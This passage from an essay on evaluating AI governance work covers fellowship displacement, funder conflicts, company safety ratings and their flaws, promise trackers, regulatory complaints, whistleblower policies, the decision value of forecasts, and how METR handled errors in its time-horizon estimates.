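Displacement probably varies a great deal between employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people from organisations in it. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated applicants may be over-represented.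 Displacement seems much less likely in Congress, where Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS fellows for about 90 openings. An extra fellow there would probably fill a seat that would otherwise stay empty.

The same interviews found that some posts stay vacant for months despite many applications, partly because organisations would rather wait than hire the wrong person. Employers may also want people whom the programmes don't train. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that research fellowships alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* makes a similar complaint about advocates, whom researchers outnumber by more than three to one in the American count. GovAI opened a track in 2026 for people with experience in communications, advocacy and operations.

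Evaluators can measure displacement by asking hiring managers who else was a finalist and what the organisation would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. The answers would also show time saved in hiring, which placement rates miss. A programme that has already screened hundreds of applicants may save the employer weeks of work.

### When funders pay for staff in government

Fellows in Congress usually cost their host offices little or nothing because somebody else pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards catastrophic risks, a priority of Open Philanthropy. That December Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology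 companies were helping to fund the AAAS's six AI fellows in Congress, one of whom was Wagstaff.

TechCongress has published the most detailed reply to such concerns. It accepts no corporate money and takes no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder. It says that funders don't influence who becomes a fellow, how fellows are trained or which offices they join, and that it avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas. Fellows must also interview with the offices, which can turn them down. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks such fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

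These rules make it harder for a funder to put a chosen person in a chosen office, but they have less effect on the views of the people who apply. If most applicants to a programme already worry about catastrophic risk, most of its fellows will too, even if no funder interferes. An evaluator could check this by confidentially asking incoming fellows about their policy views and comparing their answers with those of other congressional staff.

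Funders can also make the conflict worse by how they measure success. A foundation that credits itself with the amendments its fellows drafted gives critics good evidence that it is buying influence. A safer measure would be whether offices valued the fellows enough to pay for them. The 30 TechCongress fellows who became full-time congressional staff are good evidence of this, because Congress then paid their salaries.

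## Do company ratings change what AI companies do?

Watchdog groups try to influence companies from outside by publishing grades, tracking promises or filing complaints. Journalists like to report the grades, so a funder can easily see that people noticed them. It is much harder to tell whether any company changed its behaviour as a result.

### How raters build a score

A rater decides what to ask, which companies to cover and what to accept as evidence. Researchers or outside experts then score each company, sometimes let it reply, and combine the scores into a total.

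Three ratings cover the largest AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using the method set out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

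| | Transparency Index | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Questions | 100 indicators | 65 criteria | 37 indicators |
| What earns credit | Publishing the information | Committing to a practice in a framework | Practice that satisfies a panel of experts |
| Weights | One point for each indicator | Fixed for each criterion | Six areas count equally, and panellists choose the weights within each |
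| Highest score | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |

For the AI Safety Index, the institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They gave it to seven outside experts, who each graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each letter grade counts as a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and a company's score in an area is the average of its graders' numbers.

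| Area | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

Anthropic's letter grades average 15.3 / 6 = 2.55, but its published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the exact scores, which the letters appear to round down. That is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−, so Anthropic got a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent fall depends on two hundredths of a point.

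The choice of areas affects the grades more than the rounding does. Existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the industry's weakest area. Without it, Anthropic would have got a B−. Because the areas count equally, the four governance indicators together have as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

The Transparency Index is simpler. Two researchers separately decide whether a company has earned each point. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest, about ten points per company, by discussion. Google's lead over Amazon, 41 to 39, is too small to mean much. The researchers then sent every company its provisional score and gave it a week to make a first response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7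 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the increase presumably came from correcting the researchers' mistakes and some from new information. A funder should ask for separate figures for each, because only new information shows a change in what the company does.

SaferAI's scores are the easiest to check, since it publishes a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 decisions. Companies could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use, even though the criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power and may be hard for a young industry to meet. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%.

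### What the ratings say about the same companies

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's percentages in the table come from its July 2025 ratings, which covered five of those eight companies.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Its grade for safety frameworks | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B− | 35% |
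| Google | 41 | C | C | 20% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | C+ | 33% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | F | No framework |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | C− | 22% |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | D− | No framework |
| Mistral | 18 | F | F | No framework |
| xAI | 14 | F | D | 18% |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but several other companies' positions vary between ratings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety, because the two indexes measure different things. It releases its models for anyone to download and describes how it built them, which earned it 75% of the points for basic information about the model. But it has no safety framework, so it failed that part of the AI Safety Index.

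Google scores higher than OpenAI on transparency because of how the points are weighted. OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and Google 20%, but Google did better on training data and on access to its models. If the risk questions carried more weight, OpenAI would be ahead, as it is in the AI Safety Index.

The disagreement over Google and Meta must have another cause. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google in July 2025. The institute's panel used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, but gave Google's framework the better grade. The panellists may have weighed the criteria differently, or been impressed by the new version of the framework that Google published in September 2025. Asking them to grade the old version would show which explanation is right.

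This borrowing also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than it looks. All three ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

### Did transparency really fall?

The Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presented the fall as a change in companies' behaviour, while noting that the criteria had changed. The researchers had also changed which companies they scored. Comparing the published scores of only the companies that appear in more than one edition removes the effect of changing the company list. The 2023 scores are in Fortune (2023).

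| Companies compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The six scored every time | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |

The nine returning companies' scores fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the 17-point headline fall. The rest came from changes in which companies the Index covered. Five companies or groups that had averaged 63 in 2024, including Microsoft, left the Index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined it and averaged 22.

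Even the six points may not be due to changes in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the others became stricter. For example, a company no longer got a point for saying that its model could do "text generation". Among the returning companies, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but didn't in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

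Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. To find out how common this was, the researchers could compare the nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators. That would give only 81 pairs of scores, but both scores in each pair would measure the same thing.

The rise in 2024 is better evidence that ratings can change what companies do. The indicators were the same as in 2023, and the six companies scored every time gained 18 points, so neither new questions nor new companies can explain it. The researchers had started asking companies to submit reports, and in response each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was minor, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create training data.

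Wan and colleagues give another example. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because of the Index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the size of the Index's effect.

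Companies have meanwhile weakened more important commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after, and it stayed in first place. A funder who looked only at the grades would have missed the change. The four companies might have weakened their promises further if nobody had been rating them, but neither the grades nor the rankings can show that.

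### What happened when other industries were rated

The evidence is better in other fields, where researchers could measure behaviour separately from the rating. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied environmental ratings by KLD, which advised socially minded investors. When KLD expanded its coverage, it rated many firms for the first time, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel compared several hundred firms before and after the expansion, and found that those with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. The response was stronger where improvement was cheaper.

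Publishing bad news can have large effects. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail their customers an annual report on water quality. They estimated that it cut the suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases about workplaces that broke American safety rules. The regulator issued them only when a fine exceeded a set amount, so Johnson could compare cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry.

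Later research has challenged some of the evidence that ratings work. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and in a well-known study Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues traced the fall to the end of a regional salmonella outbreak instead. Researchers could likewise credit AI ratings with changes they didn't cause, because new laws, lawsuits and accidents also affect companies between editions.

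The closest parallel to the Transparency Index is the Aid Transparency Index, in which a small British charity, Publish What You Fund, ranks aid agencies by how much they disclose. Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver (2019) tracked donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013, before and after the rankings began, and drew on more than 150 interviews. They concluded that the ranking influenced some donors, mainly through officials who cared what their professional peers thought and learned from the exercise. This suggests that AI raters should ask who inside a company uses the rating. The Transparency Index's researchers have some evidence on this, since companies set up internal processes in 2024 to prepare their reports.

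The results from factories and water suppliers are harder to apply to AI. Inspectors and laboratories measured the violations there, but no comparable public body regularly measures how safely AI companies behave. The benefit of a better rating is also less clear for an AI company. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the Transparency Index, sell mainly to businesses. Businesses may prefer suppliers that explain their products, but consumers probably give this less attention.

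Raters could test their own influence by randomly choosing which indicators to announce in advance. Suppose the Transparency Index's researchers have 40 new indicators for the next edition. They publish a random 20 a year ahead and keep the other 20 secret. If companies satisfy 30% of each group at the start, and a year later satisfy 45% of the published indicators and 35% of the secret ones, then announcing the indicators raised disclosure by about ten percentage points. This would separate the rating's effect from the general trend, but it wouldn't show that the disclosures made anyone safer.

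### Tracking broken promises

A tracker records whether a company has done what it said it would. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published a safety policy. A company stays on such a list even if it later weakens its policy. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, records edits to companies' published policies and whether the companies have kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

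The outcome to look for is whether a company publishes a missing document or corrects an altered one. For example, xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its deadline, and the press reported it. xAI published the final version in August. This sequence is fair evidence that the Midas Project's tracker identified a real failure, but weaker evidence that it caused the correction, because xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework.

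California's law on frontier AI now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A funder should look for an inquiry by the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, or for clearer wording in the framework. The threat of fines could also lead companies to promise less, and SaferAI would mark them down for that. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions like pausing development.

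### Complaints to regulators

Anyone can file a complaint, so the number filed is almost no evidence of success. An official inquiry is better evidence, and an order or a changed decision is better still. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI over its GPT-4 model. By July the press had reported that the commission was investigating the company. The timing is consistent with the complaint having prompted the investigation, but ChatGPT was so well known by then that the regulator might well have investigated anyway. An evaluator could check whether the commission's questions covered issues that the complaint had raised and few others had.

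The evidence is stronger when the company explains its decision. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, academics and non-profits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its non-profit parent's control. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. This explanation supports a claim that the campaign contributed, but other groups had been pressing the same officials for months, and Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the plan. Critics doubted how much control the non-profit would have in practice, so an evaluator would need to check its powers after the restructuring.

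### Support for whistleblowers

Groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative advise employees who want to report dangers. They can't publish most of their cases, and counting leaks would reward them for encouraging people to take risks. Better signs of their success are a published company policy on how employees can raise concerns, and evidence that people who use it keep their jobs.

The July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A year later Anthropic had done so too, while Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details. The Index had called for publication, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative had campaigned for it. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 required large developers to give employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Interviews with the people who wrote Anthropic's policy could show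 which of these influenced the decision to publish it.

Publishing a policy is only a first step. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but faulted the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on investigating reports and checking that the system works.

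### How ratings mislead

The same gap between what companies publish and what they do affects whole ratings. The Transparency Index can give a point to a company that says it doesn't know its energy use and names the supplier that does. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat them. A company can raise its score by publishing more without changing how it builds anything. SaferAI similarly credits a commitment whether or not the company keeps it. A rater can reduce the problem by checking each year whether the company kept a few of its commitments.

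Companies can also refuse to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the Transparency Index's researchers contacted wrote reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company said that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers do that too. Microsoft declined and got no score, while the researchers scored Anthropic from public information. If refusing lets a company avoid a bad grade, the worst performers have the most reason to refuse. In SaferAI's rating, Cohere came last with 8%, but Mistral, which had published no framework, wasn't on the list. Raters should score important companies whether or not they cooperate.

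Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the participation of five companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI did not. A funder can treat participation as a modest sign that companies take a rating seriously. The institute counts participation as one of its ten indicators of information sharing, but it isn't a sign of safety.

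Deterrence is the hardest effect to see. If a company's lawyers drop a plan to weaken its safety policy because a watchdog would notice, the policy stays the same. Johnson found deterrence only because he had inspection records from many workplaces that had never appeared in a press release. There are only about a dozen large AI companies, so no such comparison is possible. Former employees or documents released in lawsuits may occasionally reveal a case of deterrence. Until they do, a watchdog can fairly say it probably deters some bad decisions, but not how many.

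The rater's own interests may also affect the grades. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Musk, who owns xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, though xAI's failing grade doesn't suggest favouritism. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic, so the impartiality of a rater that takes Open Philanthropy's money and ranks Anthropic first may reasonably be questioned. One of the Transparency Index's researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work.

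The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows how serious such pressure can become. It ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and governments changed laws to improve their position. In 2021 outside investigators found that the bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's ranking in the 2018 edition while the bank was seeking support for a capital increase. The bank then ended the report. Published scoring rules would not have revealed the interference, because the staff changed the data. A funder should therefore ask a rater for its list of donors and for each company's score before anyone outside the scoring team saw it.

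## When is a forecast useful to a policymaker?

Company ratings describe what companies have already done, but officials often have to decide before anyone knows what the next AI systems will be able to do. Forecasting organisations give them probabilities, which anyone can later compare with what happened. A funder can therefore measure accuracy more exactly in forecasting than almost anywhere else in AI governance. It is much harder to find out whether an accurate forecast improved a decision.

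### Who makes the forecasts

The online platform Metaculus invites the public to estimate probabilities and numbers. Its 2026 questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March, according to *FutureEval spring results*.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have proven records on earlier questions. Because it surveys the same people each time, it can track who changes their mind and when. An official who sees only the panel's median answer misses how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's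 own uncertainty for the other half.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a public platform that aimed to inform American policy. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started its first version, and the University of Maryland relaunched it in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy. RAND (2024) announced that it was taking over the platform, which it has since closed. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions.

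Forecasters also need measurements to base their estimates on and to check what happened. Epoch AI collects data on AI models and runs FrontierMath, a test with very hard mathematics problems. METR estimates models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that METR expects the model to complete half the time.

### Scoring a forecast

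For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The evaluator averages the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Suppose someone believes an event has a 0.7 chance but reports q. Her expected score is

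0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when q is 0.7. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster who shares her information can remove it.

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't much use to a policymaker. Suppose ten of 100 bills become law. Ana gives every bill a 10% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a policymaker decide which bills to watch. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09. Ben gives 50% to 20 bills, ten of which pass, and 0% to the other 80, all of which fail. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his Brier score is 0.05.

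Ana's 0.09 also looks better than the score of an expert on close elections. If every race has a 60% favourite and the expert knows this exactly, she should expect to score 0.24. So Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions. RAND ranked its forecasters by a relative Brier score, which compares each person with the crowd on the same question. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the questions it gave to AI systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals have won every such comparison so far.

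Comparisons between people and AI systems are often less careful. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and wrote that the best of them only "ostensibly" beat the human crowd, and they did significantly worse than expert forecasters. The questions that resolve soonest may also be unrepresentative. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions in FRI's test of AI forecasters skew towards the shortest time spans. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but an official planning three years ahead should share its concern.

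### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

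A reader of that post noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' 14% was about two problems. The experts still underestimated the models, but they missed by only three problems, which is weaker evidence that they misunderstood AI than the percentages suggest.

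An earlier, broader tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, and 38 of the nearer-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A funder should therefore ask for scores by subject, since a good average can hide a poor record on AI.

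Extending a trend line also gave answers that were too low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Horizons had been doubling every six or seven months, which would have meant less than threefold growth over the next nine months. They grew about sixfold, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which would still leave nearly fivefold growth.

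### Questions that nobody can score in time

Officials also want to know about events decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether the researchers had learned from AI's progress or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. A funder can't settle this by waiting, because nobody can score a forecast for 2047 until long after the grant has ended.

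Forecasts of very unlikely events are even harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to score the forecasts. If none happens, the concerned group will score 0.04 and the sceptics almost zero, but that outcome would be only weak evidence against the 20% forecast.

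The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. The answers will give the two sides something to learn from before 2100, though a good short-term forecaster may still be wrong about the long term. Benchmark scores don't seem to be good cruxes. Josh Rosenberg, who runs FRI, wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that in the 2022 tournament, disagreements about AI's impact didn't depend on progress on existing benchmarks, so a panel could predict every benchmark score correctly without helping an official decide whom to believe about the larger risks.

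### What a forecast is worth

A forecast is useful to an official if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a government can spend 10 to prepare for a kind of cyberattack and so prevent a loss of 100. If the attack has probability p, doing nothing costs 100 × p on average, so preparing is cheaper when p is above 10%.

| Estimate before the forecast | Estimate after it | What the government does | Value of the forecast |
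|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | Prepares instead of doing nothing | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| 30% | 50% | Prepares, as it would have anyway | 0 |
| 15% | 8% | Does nothing instead of preparing | 10 − 8 = 2 |

These values assume the new estimates are right. On the same assumption, moving from 30% to 50% improves the expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04, while moving from 8% to 15% improves it by 0.07², or about 0.005. The move from 30% to 50% therefore improves accuracy about eight times as much, but it has no value to this government.

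The same forecast could be worth something to another government. If preparing cost that government 40, it should prepare only if the risk is above 40%, so a forecast that moved its estimate from 30% to 50% would change its decision and be worth 10. And if preparing prevented only half the loss, the original government should prepare only if the risk is above 20%, instead of 10%, and learning that the risk was 15% would change nothing. Officials may therefore need a forecast of how well a safeguard works as much as a forecast of the danger. Rosenberg said his institute has often found such conditional forecasts the most helpful, for example forecasts of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI cyberattacks.

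A funder also has to pay for a forecast before knowing what it will be. Suppose the government's estimate starts at 8%, and there is a 40% chance that forecasters will raise it to 15% and a 60% chance that they will lower it to about 3%. Only the higher estimate would change the government's decision, and that change is worth 5, so the forecast is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 in advance. It isn't worth commissioning at a price of 3, even if the forecasters turn out to be excellent.

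Before paying for a forecast, a funder can ask the official who would use it what she would do if the probability were 5%, 20% or 50%. If she gives the same reply each time, the forecast may still interest her but won't affect that decision.

### Signs that officials used a forecast

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An official asked for the question | Somebody expected to use the answer | She may want support for a decision she has already made |
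| A decision document cites the forecast | The writer knew about it | The decision might have been the same without it |
| Official reports reuse the data | The writers trust the source | The reports may not affect any decision |
| An official recorded her plans before and after | The forecast may have changed them | Few officials will do this, and other news may have arrived in between |

Governments could produce some of this evidence themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes both a simple formal process for policymakers to request forecasts and a review of how forecasts influenced decisions. The requests would show demand, and the review could show whether anyone acted on the forecasts.

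RAND's platform had the first of these. Researchers and the policymakers they supported sent in requests, and staff broke each broad question into smaller ones that forecasters could answer, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In one case, researchers wanted to know whether China could build advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips, and how American export controls were affecting its strategy. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts, and a team member said the results would help inform proposed policies. A US government stakeholder also asked for forecasts on topics including China's AI technology and conflict in Syria.

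These requests are good evidence that people wanted the forecasts. But RAND's review of the year (2024) mostly described future uses and named no decision that the forecasts had changed. It also reported 32,565 forecasts, 36,567 comments and 4,943 upvotes, which are outputs. The closure doesn't show that the forecasts were useless, because programmes close for many reasons. RAND could still make the record more informative by listing which of the 409 questions officials requested and what they did with the answers.

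The clearest public case of a useful FRI forecast involves a funder's decision. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament expected most existing AI benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better ones and cited the tournament in its public write-up. Rosenberg says FRI was told that the tournament had played a part in the decision. This is fair evidence that the forecast contributed, but Open Philanthropy is a foundation that had also funded FRI, and a government might be harder to persuade.

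Rosenberg also says that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior American national security officials. The institute has shown most of the details only to its funders, much as advocates can show their edits to bills only in private. Its public evidence includes citations in the International AI Safety Report and Stanford's yearly AI Index, and it has set targets for more prominent ones. Such citations have the same faults as other policy citations.

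### The dispute over forecasting grants

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that there is too little such evidence to justify the money spent. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have put close to $100 million into forecasting. He gives rough amounts for the main recipients, not an itemised total. He can point to hens freed from cages, lives saved from malaria and AI laws that passed or nearly passed, but not to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision.

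The comparison with malaria is too harsh, for the same reasons that any AI governance work is hard to measure. His other test is better. He argues that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions, whereas donors have mostly paid for platforms and tools. Officials seldom buy think-tank reports either, so forecasts could be valuable even if officials don't buy them. But an official paying for a second round of forecasts would be much better evidence of their value than an official attending a presentation.

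Rosenberg, who has a professional stake in whether forecasting is useful, thinks it should be judged against think tanks and data organisations such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also diffuse. He concedes that forecasting's impact "has been far from the dream" he had for it, and says FRI still needs to get better at identifying accurate forecasters on AI and at matching its questions to what decision-makers need.

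Some commenters doubted that influence would be a good thing. One thought the institute's advice might have made companies' safety policies worse, because the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of only 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. If that figure is far too low, a company that relied on it would take too few precautions. So evidence that a company used a forecast doesn't show that the forecast helped. Another commenter, on the copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* posted to the forum LessWrong, agreed that the record so far isn't great but expected forecasting to become more useful as AGI gets closer and the important questions become easier to define.

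A commenter who works on a platform for social science predictions suggested pooling the confidential cases and estimating how much money forecasts affect. For example, if forecasts inform 1% of a $10 billion annual budget and make that spending 2% more effective, they are worth $2 million a year. Both percentages would be guesses at first, but an organisation could check the share of the budget by listing the programmes whose staff had asked for forecasts.

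Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund on 30 March 2026, but it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund (a later section covers its grantmakers' own predictions). Forecasting now presumably has to compete for funding with other ways of making AI safer, though the closure doesn't settle the dispute.

### Admitting error

Groups that supply measurements rarely influence a single identifiable decision. Their work is useful only if others can rely on it, so an evaluator should look at how they handle their mistakes. METR has published enough about its mistakes to serve as an example.

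METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where it has no usable record, and lets each model attempt each task several times. It then fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, for example, the model has a one-in-three chance on a task twice as long as its horizon.

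In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher explained that a mistaken setting had made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. He also described problems he hadn't fixed. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the method would have given it only nine if it had done better and solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The few short tasks it failed made the curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

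*How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique, pointed out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and that companies could train for them because their topics were public. METR tested part of this by leaving out the tasks whose full text was public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the researcher suspected that the drop came from a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well.

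Policymakers should pay more attention to the long-run trend in time horizons than to one model's number. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI reported. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked for forecasts of METR's horizons, but METR may be unable to provide a reliable figure for scoring those forecasts.

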